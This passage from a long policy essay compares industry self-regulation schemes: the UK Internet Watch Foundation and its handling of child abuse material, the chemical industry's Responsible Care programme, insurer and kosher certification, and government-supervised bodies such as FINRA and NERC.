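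A threat of prosecution has its own weakness, because the court may acquit and every other company would then know that it could safely do the same. Good behaviour also can't remove an existing law. The most an industry can get is agreement on what a responsible company should do, which its members can cite if the police pursue them anyway.

### The summer of 1996

The images were in newsgroups, public discussion boards on Usenet. Providers kept copies of the posts on their servers so that customers could read them. According to the IWF's *Our history*, the police thought this might count as publication under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The Independent's *Internet outrage as firm censors access* reported that a provider's managers and staff could in theory be liable to arrest. A university researcher had just gone to prison for three years for running a library of child abuse images.

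At a meeting in early August, Superintendent Mike Hoskins of the Metropolitan Police told providers that if they didn't deal with the problem, the police would. On 14 August the science and technology minister, Ian Taylor, said that without self-regulation he expected "increasingly strong calls for legislation" and that "the police will inevitably move to act against service providers" (UPI, *Britain urges Internet clean-up*, 1996).

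By then the police had sent more than 140 providers a list of about 130 newsgroups to block. Newsbytes reported that week that the police hoped the providers' cooperation would make "an enforcement policy" unnecessary. The police had not yet prosecuted any provider, but they let it be known that they were planning a raid to set up a test case.

The list began with groups openly devoted to child abuse, but it also included groups for erotic pictures of cheerleaders and centrefolds. Parliament had not debated the list. The Independent reported that many providers called the request censorship and argued that the pictures would move to groups with more innocent names, where children might come across them. Pipex, the largest provider, had already dropped the groups that its trade association considered risky. Its solicitor, Sally Weatherall, told Newsbytes that this was "a commercial decision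 because of the legal issues. It isn't a moral issue".

Demon Internet resisted at first, and the *Observer* accused one of its directors of giving paedophiles access to abuse images. According to Times Higher Education's *Vice police rely on netiquette, not legislation*, the police later said that most companies, including Demon, had complied.

### The agreement

On 23 September two trade associations and a new foundation announced an agreement called R3 Safety-Net, for "rating, reporting and responsibility". They had worked it out in talks that the Department of Trade and Industry arranged with the police and the Home Office. Peter Dawe, a former chairman of Pipex, had set up the foundation, and his charitable trust offered up to £500,000 to start it. The foundation soon became the Internet Watch Foundation.

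*England's take on cyberporn*, a mailing-list post, reproduces the agreement. Under the heading "Self Protection", the providers wrote that a common understanding of reasonable steps could provide "a defence for service providers against prosecution". The government accepted this arrangement, and in October Taylor told Parliament that existing law already gave the scheme "effective statutory backing" and that "No new regulation is needed" (Hansard, 1996). The Independent reported that European ministers also leaned towards a voluntary code of this kind instead of new EU legislation.

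Under the rating part of the plan, providers were supposed to make customers label their own web pages for sex, violence and bad language. According to notes added to Demon's *Rating and Reporting presentation* (1996), this was so unpopular that Demon backed down. The reporting part survived, backed by the threat of prosecution.

*Review of the Internet Watch Foundation*, written by the children's charity Childnet about two years after the launch, pointed out that some providers belonged to neither trade association and so were not covered. One of the associations had no binding code, only statements of best practice. Childnet also compared removing single posts from newsgroups full of illegal material to bailing out a bath with the tap running. It wanted the government to step in if the industry could not agree on firmer terms. The review that followed in 1999 commended the IWF, according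 to Hansard (1999), and the IWF relaunched the next year with an independent chair.

### What the IWF does

Anyone can report a web page or image to the IWF anonymously. An analyst checks it against British law and traces the server that holds it. If the server is in Britain, the IWF sends the hosting company a notice to remove the material and tells the police. If it is abroad, the IWF passes the report to a hotline or police force in that country. Since 2014 its analysts have also searched for material themselves. They assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

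Child sexual abuse images hosted abroad can be slow to remove, so the IWF also keeps a list of web addresses for companies to block in the meantime. *The Internet Investigation Report*, from the public inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA), found that about 70 companies used the list, which the IWF updated twice a day. It held 5,800 addresses on one day in May 2019. In 2015 BT's filter stopped an average of 36,738 attempts a day to reach such images. Facebook began discussing the list in 2014 but still had not adopted it five years later, which the inquiry found hard to understand. British law did not require anyone to use the list, so Facebook ran little risk of prosecution by waiting.

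### The fall from 18% to less than 1%

The IWF's best-known result is the fall in Britain's share of the material it finds. The figures below come from the IWF. The Church Times (2016) reported those for 2015, except the number of British addresses, which is calculated from the percentage.

| Year | Confirmed web addresses worldwide | On UK servers | UK share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | – | 18% |
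| 2015 | 68,092 | about 140 | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 291,273 | 987 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 310,437 | 951 | 0.30% |

Britain has become a difficult place to host this material. The IWF's *Geographic Insights* reports that in 2025 hosts removed more than 88% of the British addresses within 24 hours of a notice. This is one of the strongest compliance records of any industry body described so far.

But the percentage does not measure how much abuse material exists or how many people see it. A country's share can fall because the material has moved elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2025 the Netherlands' share dropped from 29% to 11%, which the IWF attributes largely to effective monitoring and fast removal. Meanwhile, Bulgaria's share rose from 9% to 28% because of a few sites, and the worldwide total went up. Britain's share was low in both 2015 and 2025, but the number of British addresses was several times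 higher in 2025. According to the IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery*, a single website caused most of the increase from 287 British addresses in 2023 to 987 in 2024.

The starting figure is also uncertain. The hotline received its first report on 21 October 1996, so if the 18% comes from its own reports, it covers about ten weeks. Most early reports concerned newsgroup posts, which were stored on many servers at once, while most later ones concern web pages with a single location. The IWF also counts by the location of the server. It has found companies that lease servers abroad and whose only presence in Britain is an address, and it does not count their pages as British.

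The IWF's *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018) reports that the think tank Demos credited the IWF's model of self-regulation with the fall but considered the global problem as big as ever. That credit is plausible, though the police deserve some of it because they could have charged a British host that ignored a notice. Providers also earned little from these images, and no reputable company wanted to defend them. The case is therefore weak evidence that fear of prosecution would work as well on an industry that had to give up something profitable.

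### Pressure to block, and the Wikipedia page

BT began blocking the addresses on the IWF's list in 2004. Two years later a Home Office minister promised that every provider would do so by the end of 2007. By mid-2008 coverage had reached 95%, and the government was looking for ways to cover the rest. One of the holdouts, Zen Internet, doubted that the list worked but joined the IWF in September 2009. No law obliged providers to block the addresses, but central government was a large customer, and from March 2010 it required companies that sold it internet services to do so.

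On 5 December 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia article about a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions to the list. The article showed the original cover, a photograph of a naked girl. A reader had reported the picture, and the IWF judged it potentially illegal, although shops still sold the album. The IWF estimated that the block affected 95% of Britain's residential internet users.

The block also stopped many people from editing Wikipedia. Providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering computers, so thousands of people looked like one person making a huge number of changes, and Wikipedia's defences against vandalism shut them out. After four days the IWF removed the page from its list, citing how long the image had existed and how widely available it was, though it still considered the image potentially unlawful.

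### A private body with public power

Critics argue that a body with this much influence over what people can read should answer to a court. The IWF decides, without a hearing, whether a page is probably illegal. It does not publish its list, and the owner of a blocked page might never find out. In 2008 some providers showed customers only a "page not found" message in place of blocked pages. The objection dates from the arrangement's early days. According to *internet monitoring, UK* (1998), a press article reposted to a mailing list, the understanding between police and providers over newsgroups mattered because it might escape judicial review.

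The threat of prosecution gives internet providers little reason to question the IWF's judgement, because a provider that leaves an illegal page accessible risks a criminal charge, while one that blocks a legal page loses almost nothing. Wikipedia had millions of readers to notice the block and complain, but a small site would not have had that protection.

When the IWF adds a page to its list, nobody tests its judgement as a court case would, and the results of court cases can surprise the people who referred them. The IWF once passed the police a violent sexual story about a pop group, and prosecutors charged the author, arguing that the group's young fans could easily find the story. They dropped the case after the defence showed that only someone looking for such a story would find it.

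The IWF's defenders can answer that publishing the list would give offenders a directory, and that courts could not rule on hundreds of new addresses a day. Most of the IWF's trustees come from outside the industry. Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, audited its respect for human rights and said in 2013 that he was "deeply impressed" by its staff. These are good reasons to trust the analysts with clear cases, which are probably the great majority, but weaker reasons for having no independent ruling on a case like the album cover, where the law is uncertain and delay would do less harm.

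### After the Online Safety Act

In 2020 the public inquiry called the IWF's removal work a "genuine success story", according to the IWF (2020), but it also wanted the government to make companies screen material before users could upload it. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal material, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. In its first codes, in December 2024, Ofcom told platforms to scan for known abuse images (Ray-Hill, 2024, *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*). Platforms do this with hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a copy of an image.

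When the duties took effect in 2025, Ofcom began with file-sharing services. Some installed hash matching and others blocked British users, according to Ofcom (2026). Since 7 April 2026, services have also had to report the abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency. Ofcom announced further rules on 16 November 2026. Large platforms would have to look for uncatalogued abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

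The IWF needed Parliament's help to deal with AI tools that generate images of child abuse. A 1994 law already covered simulated images, so IWF analysts could treat realistic AI-generated ones as criminal from the start. They found 8,029 such images and videos in 2025, according to Henrys in *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. The number of realistic videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. But a hotline can act only on material that somebody has shared, not on software that produces new images on a private computer. In February 2025 the government announced new offences of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The IWF had campaigned for such a law.

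The Online Safety Act has built on the IWF rather than replaced it. In November 2025 the IWF and Ofcom signed an agreement under which the IWF supplies data and advice to the regulator, and companies can use its hashes and lists to meet their legal duties. The IWF did not prevent legislation, if that was ever its purpose after 1996, and it supported the Act. The Act also partly resolves the objection about accountability, because Parliament has now approved the duty to act and a public regulator enforces it, though an IWF analyst still makes the initial decision that an image belongs on the list.

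## Whether self-regulation works only when the state stands behind it

The IWF, like every other body described so far, began while a government was putting pressure on its industry. Many scholars conclude that self-regulation works only when the state stands behind it. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Complying with a code costs a firm money.
2. A firm that breaks the code while others keep it saves that money and still enjoys the code's protection.
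3. Only the state can make breaking the code cost more than it saves.
4. Self-regulation therefore lasts only while the state threatens to act.

If self-regulation works only when the state stands behind it, lawmakers who rely on an industry's code have to maintain the threat of legislation for as long as they rely on the code. If it can work without the state, an insurer or a large customer might be able to apply the pressure instead.

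### Where the argument is open to doubt

Complying sometimes saves a firm more than it costs. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, and one that prevents an explosion avoids having to rebuild. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how a trade association might change its members' behaviour without penalties. It could embarrass laggards in front of other chief executives, change what managers regard as normal, or share methods that reduce both pollution and costs. Sharing such methods works even without monitoring, but it gives firms no reason to take precautions that cost more than they save.

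Some firms also lose by defecting. King and Lenox point out that a company as large as Du Pont may comply whatever the others do, because so much of the industry's reputation is its own. In the ten-firm example, a firm with a tenth of the industry would voluntarily follow a code that cost the whole industry up to 3 million. A firm with half the industry would follow one that cost the industry up to 15 million, because it would bear half the cost of a law and its departure would raise the chance of a law more than a smaller firm's would.

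Firms are more tempted to defect when outsiders cannot tell who is complying. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses two dangers besides free-riding. One is adverse selection, in which firms with poor records join a scheme to hide among better ones. The other is moral hazard, in which members make less effort once the scheme protects their reputation.

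The claim that only the state can punish defectors is the easiest to challenge, because film distributors, comics wholesalers and the nuclear utilities' insurer all punished them or could have. But governments were also threatening these industries, so these cases cannot show that private punishment would be enough by itself.

The conclusion that self-regulation needs a continuing threat is also doubtful, though a threat may be necessary to start it. Hollywood studios kept submitting their films for approval, and shops kept refusing to sell violent games to most children, after the threats against them had weakened.

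### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides the best test of a code without sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. One company's accident could therefore harm all the others, as was true of the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island.

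In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They prescribed procedures rather than results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could have satisfied it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

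Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, which nobody can do for INPO. They used federal reports on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report as an emergency after a smaller spill. The threshold is 1 pound for a poison such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so they counted a pound of arsenic 5,000 times as heavily as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a plant would normally produce given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

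The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more than similar companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. This gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made its members worse, though more confident that it had not made them better.

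The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it. Without the comparison between members and non-members, the association could have presented its members' share of the fall in emissions as the programme's achievement.

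The companies may have joined because they were finding pollution hard to cut, so their slow progress could reflect who joined rather than what the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would make all its plants members, but it would not directly cause Dow to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

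Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The working paper, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its calculations. The amount of harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

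The same two economists found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting rate. Even the smaller reduction meant savings of $180 million a year. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure from regulators over pollution led firms to join but did not affect accidents in any other way.

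The programme may have worked better on accidents because a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents. An explosion wrecks the plant, injures workers and makes the news. Routine emissions cost the company little, and King and Lenox needed a large database and a lot of statistical work to find out which plants were doing badly. If this explanation is right, the code worked where companies already had a reason to comply but failed where only the public would have gained.

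Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Members welcomed this, but it weakened the shared risk that had made them act. Unlike fishermen who ignore a catch limit and soon run out of fish, a chemical company that ignores a pollution code suffers only if people notice. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion instead of the members' conduct.

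### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" inspect companies and impose sanctions. Responsible Care adopted part of this idea by requiring its members, from 2005, to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

Requiring third-party certification had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small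 benefit, since accidents are rare and a plant's emissions may hardly change for years until it replaces its equipment.

One likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors can check only what a code requires. If it requires a programme for reducing waste, a company can pass by having one, even if its waste stays the same. An audit also achieves little if nothing happens to a company that fails it. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists impartial checks among the features successful programmes share, along with a forum for changing the rules and someone who can discipline members, whether a government or a campaign group.

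### Threats and inspectors

The state can stand behind self-regulation through the threat of a law or through a regulator that already inspects the firms. The threat of a law weakens as public alarm fades, but a regulator can return every year and act against a single company. INPO had both kinds of backing. The Environmental Protection Agency already regulated the chemical industry's pollution, but it did not enforce Responsible Care.

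Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide evidence that monitoring and explicit threats affect self-regulation differently. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Regulators may have threatened mainly the facilities they trusted least, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. But a manager who makes a promise to escape a penalty has less reason to keep it once the threat of that penalty has passed.

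Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. This counts against the hope that self-regulation will reform an industry's worst firms, and it fits King and Lenox's finding that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on firms' willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* similarly accepts that fear of regulation can lead firms to start or improve a scheme, but says that monitoring without explicit threats may do more to improve results.

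The European paper and plastics agreements that Héritier and Eckert studied support the same conclusion, because market incentives explained how well each industry performed once the threat had receded. Paper mills can use waste paper as raw material, so they have a commercial reason, which plastics makers may lack, to keep their recycling promises.

### A comparison of 161 voluntary schemes

*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British conservation charity, is the widest comparison. It covers 161 voluntary schemes from around the world, on environmental and other subjects. Each scheme could score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three criteria: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious compared with the problem, and how many firms took part.

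The RSPB combined the scores by averaging and by multiplying them. Multiplying is harsher but often more sensible. If a scheme has demanding targets that its members always meet, but hardly any firms join, it scores 1 for targets, 1 for compliance and 0 for participation. Its average is 0.67 and its product is 0, which is closer to what the public gets from it.

Of the 161 schemes, 82% did poorly on at least one question. Weak targets were the most common fault, affecting 78% of the schemes whose ambition the RSPB could judge. Among schemes that operated under a credible threat of regulation or alongside other measures such as taxes, 34% scored at least 0.5 on every question the RSPB could answer, compared with 8% of the rest.

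That difference supports the view that the state matters, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the threat. The better group combines schemes under threat with schemes that operated alongside a tax or a law, and a tax may improve firms' behaviour even if the scheme does nothing. The other group includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about threats. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had scores on all three questions, and a scheme judged on one question has fewer chances to fail. For the vast majority, the RSPB could not tell whether the scheme had caused any change. The charity also campaigns for environmental laws, so it had an interest in the result, though three academics reviewed a draft.

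About two-thirds of the schemes with the state's support still did poorly on at least one question, so a lot can evidently go wrong even when a threat or a tax backs a scheme.

### Strong threats that produced little

The European Commission threatened to legislate for the intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between lorries, trains and ships, but the threat did not have the predicted effect. Meyer, in a paper published by the London School of Economics, calls the outcome "rather puzzling". The threat should have worked, because it seemed very credible and European institutions had comparatively high control over the private talks.

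Several of the earlier American cases are easier to explain. Comics publishers let their 1948 code collapse within about two years, even as towns and states were passing laws against them. Film studios evaded the Production Code in 1932 although religious groups were calling for federal regulation. Cigarette companies set up an elaborate body in 1964, but their advertising hardly changed. In each case, as in the ten-firm example, the threat applied to the whole industry, while an individual company could ignore the code or leave it with little consequence.

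### Private enforcement with little threat from the state

Insurers' self-interest can sustain product testing even when no law is in prospect. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers to find out which electrical products were likely to start fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers wanted accurate results because they had to pay when a building burned down. They could also charge more for a building with unsafe wiring or refuse to cover it, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products.

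Many American cities and states later wrote certification into their building and electrical codes, and federal workplace rules now require it for much electrical equipment. The laboratory falls outside a strict definition of self-regulation, because insurers set it up to judge other companies' products. It is still a good counterexample to the claim that only a government can make defection expensive.

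Kosher certification relies less on the state. In the early twentieth century, American butchers often sold non-kosher meat as kosher. New York made this a crime in 1915, but fraud remained common. Private agencies, mostly run by Orthodox Jewish organisations and rabbis, gradually built a more reliable system. A food company pays an agency to inspect its factory and ingredients, and in return may print the agency's symbol on its packets. If the company cheats, it can lose the symbol and many of its observant customers.

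Food companies pay the kosher agencies that judge them, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis. The kosher agencies' dependence on one another helps keep them careful. A biscuit made under one agency's supervision may contain flavourings that another has certified, so agencies have to decide whose certificates to accept, and a careless agency loses business. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down New York's kosher fraud laws because they enforced an Orthodox definition of kosher, and private certification continued. The agencies still need courts, since trademark law lets them sue a company that copies their symbol, but any business has that protection, and it involves no threat to regulate the food industry.

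In both cases, someone who would suffer from a bad product could refuse to buy or insure it. People living beside a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it and cannot avoid its smoke. The argument for state backing is therefore much stronger when the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the firm.

Large customers sometimes take up the interests of such people. Loke writes that pharmaceutical companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might misuse them. Agreement was easier to reach because four suppliers had 80% of the market. After the suppliers had written their standards, the US health department published its own, which Loke found weaker than either of the two private standards. But the state still had some influence, because the anthrax attacks of 2001 had made further regulation of biotechnology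 look likely, and big drug companies have regulators of their own to worry about.

Börzel and Risse suggest that firms may cooperate even where governments are too weak to threaten them, because they fear that disorder would ruin their business, because local communities expect them to, or because a foreign government or international organisation is pressing them. Pressure from abroad is only a partial exception to the argument that self-regulation needs a state behind it, since a state is still applying the pressure.

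### The bodies that nobody studies

Historians mostly write about self-regulatory bodies that survived long enough to matter. Suppose that 100 industries face a serious threat of legislation, thirty set up a body, and ten of these bodies are still working a decade later. If historians write only about those ten, readers will see that every success began under threat, but not that 90 of the threatened industries had no lasting success. Readers would also miss industries that regulated themselves without a threat, because no Senate hearing had drawn attention to them. They therefore could not tell whether a threat makes success more likely, which requires comparing the success rates with and without one.

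Loke found 20 possible cases by searching online, skimming the literature and asking colleagues, but kept only the six that were relevant and reasonably well documented. Such a search would seldom have turned up an attempt at self-governance that failed in its first year. The RSPB relied on published reports and evaluations, so it too would have missed schemes that ended before anyone evaluated them.

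A different kind of selection makes codes look worse than they are. Nash, writing in a National Academies volume, found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. These industries would probably have had poor records with or without a code, so comparing them with the rest of the economy would understate the code's effect. King and Lenox avoided that mistake by comparing chemical companies with one another, but they still had to deal with differences between members and non-members.

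### The cases compared

The judgements in this table are rough, particularly those about how strong the threat was. "Result" means the clearest known change in what firms did or in the harm.

| Case | Pressure from the state | What a defector could lose | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film code, 1930 | Growing | Very little | Trade association, with a jury of producers | Frequent evasion |
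| Film code, 1934 | Strong, alongside a boycott | Distribution and the best cinemas | Trade association | High compliance, no proven benefit to the public |
| Comics, 1954 | Strong in the states, vague in Congress | Access to wholesalers | Trade association | High compliance, no proven benefit to the public |
| Cigarettes, 1964 | Strong | A fine it could avoid by leaving | Independent administrator | Little change in advertising |
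| Nuclear power, 1979 | Strong, with a standing regulator | Insurance | Other utilities, and federal inspectors | Probably safer plants |
| Chemicals, 1989 | Some, with a standing regulator that did not enforce the code | Membership, in theory | Nobody outside, until certification | No cut in emissions, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Video games, 1994 | Strong, with a deadline | Shelf space for publishers, bad publicity for shops | Ratings board, and federal undercover shoppers | Far fewer sales to children |
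| Internet providers, 1996 | Threat of prosecution | Its defence against criminal charges | Hotline analysts | Fast removal, little hosting in Britain |
| Electrical testing, from 1894 | Little at first | Affordable fire insurance for its customers | Insurers' laboratory | Widespread testing |
| Kosher food | Little | The symbol and observant customers | Certifiers' inspectors | More reliable labels |

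Electrical testing and kosher certification worked with little threat from the state, so the table does not support the claim that self-regulation works only with state backing. It does support a weaker claim, that where a code clearly changed what firms did, a firm that broke it usually had something to lose itself. Sometimes private parties could impose that loss, and in other cases only a prosecutor or regulator could.

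Six conditions seem to make self-regulation more likely to work:

- Firms believe that a law is likely but that they can still avoid it. This matters most at the beginning, when they are deciding whether to set up a body and how strict to make it.
- A gatekeeper can refuse to deal with a firm that breaks the code, as Hollywood's distributors could from 1934.
- The firms have a shared fate, which gives careful ones a reason to discipline careless ones. Chemical companies had this too, so it is not enough unless they also have some means of applying pressure.
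- Outsiders can see when a firm breaks the code. An undercover child either buys the game or does not, whereas people can argue endlessly about whether an advertisement makes drinking look glamorous.
- Someone independent inspects the firms and measures results as well as procedures. The weak effect of certification on Responsible Care is a warning about audits that lack consequences.
- A regulator with legal powers is ready to act if the industry's own body fails, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom.

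Work on other kinds of regulation supports parts of this list. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies ran some of these systems and industry groups ran others. Compliance was less widespread where verification or enforcement was weak, where the standards were poor, or where the body in charge lacked authority and expertise.

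Ten cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions matters, especially since several tend to occur together. After a disaster, for example, an industry is likely to face both a threat of legislation and a shared fate. Kosher certification works without some of the conditions. Meeting them also doesn't make a code worth enforcing. The Comics Code had a credible threat and a very effective gatekeeper behind it, which made it easier to enforce rules that nobody had shown to protect children.

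## Industry bodies supervised by a government agency

The threat of legislation fades with public alarm, so Congress has sometimes written the threat into a statute. Such a statute requires every firm in an industry to join and fund a private body whose rules an agency must approve. In the strongest version, the agency can also impose its own rules. A firm in the ten-firm example could save 3 million by leaving the code, but under this kind of statute it could leave only by giving up the business.

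### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

In the early 1930s American stock exchanges disciplined their own members, but nobody disciplined dealers who traded shares elsewhere. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form associations that would register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and punish members who broke the rules. Speaking of the exchanges, William Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government should keep a loaded shotgun behind the door but preferably never use it.

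The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but members could not give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so nonmembers could hardly compete. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms and relies on their fees. FINRA also collects fines, but it keeps them separate from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them (FINRA, 2026), so its staff have less reason to punish firms just to raise money.

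FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and members of the public have the rest. The board appoints the public governors from candidates proposed by its nominating committee, so neither investors nor the SEC chooses them.

According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-01*, its board votes to send a draft rule to the SEC, the SEC publishes it for comment, and the rule takes effect only after the SEC approves it. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide, according to *Finra proposes nixing recordkeeping rules for outside RIA activity*, an article from PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors. The decision can take longer. FINRA proposed changes to its underwriting rules on 22 January 2026, and an SEC release (2026) shows that the agency was still dealing with them on 23 April.

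Suppose a FINRA examiner suspects a broker of trading constantly in a pensioner's account to earn commissions. The broker's firm has to hand over its records of the trades. If the evidence looks strong, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint. Most cases settle, but if the broker contests the complaint, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decide it. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose decision stands unless FINRA's board decides to review the case. In its *Proposed Rule Change Relating to National Adjudicatory Council Composition, Member Terms* (2016), FINRA sought to give this council 15 members, most of them from outside the industry. A broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

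### The electricity body that became compulsory

Power companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. For decades they followed its standards voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees. FirstEnergy, which also owned the Davis-Besse reactor, had not cut the trees back. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but NERC had no authority to fine it.

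Congress made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write and enforce them, and since 2007 NERC has been able to impose fines, subject to FERC's review. NERC's trustees have no ties to the power companies, but industry experts draft the standards and the industry votes on them. Customers pay the cost through their electricity bills.

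FERC has less control over NERC than the SEC has over FINRA. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot do much if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises.

FERC's inability to write standards itself may have mattered in Texas. After a cold spell shut down power plants there in 2011, NERC issued a voluntary guideline on preparing for winter. In February 2021 a worse cold spell shut down many plants again, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved NERC's first compulsory cold-weather standards that August. An agency with the power to write the standards could have acted sooner, though it might not have.

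### Nasdaq's missing eighths

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, failed badly in the 1990s. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, both in eighths of a dollar, and kept the difference. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that for many of the largest Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. The gap between the two prices was therefore usually at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would lose at least $250 to the gap, rather than $125.

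In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not properly investigated the dealers or enforced its rules, and that the dealers had undue influence over it. In the settlement, NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including an independent internal audit and more people from outside the industry in its governance (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary the same year (SEC, 2009) and sold its interest in Nasdaq in 2006.

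NASD had been under federal supervision for more than fifty years by then, yet two academics using price data exposed the problem. But once the SEC knew, it could make NASD change. When Lorillard left the cigarette companies' code in 1966, nobody had comparable power over the code or the company.

The reform may not last. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. Public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the two groups' combined seats. Industry members could also hold a majority on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, but not on the audit committee. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the 1996 settlement ended when it gave up Nasdaq, and that its professional staff and the SEC protect its independence. It has a point about Nasdaq, but brokers still have an interest in lenient rules.

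### Complaints about FINRA now

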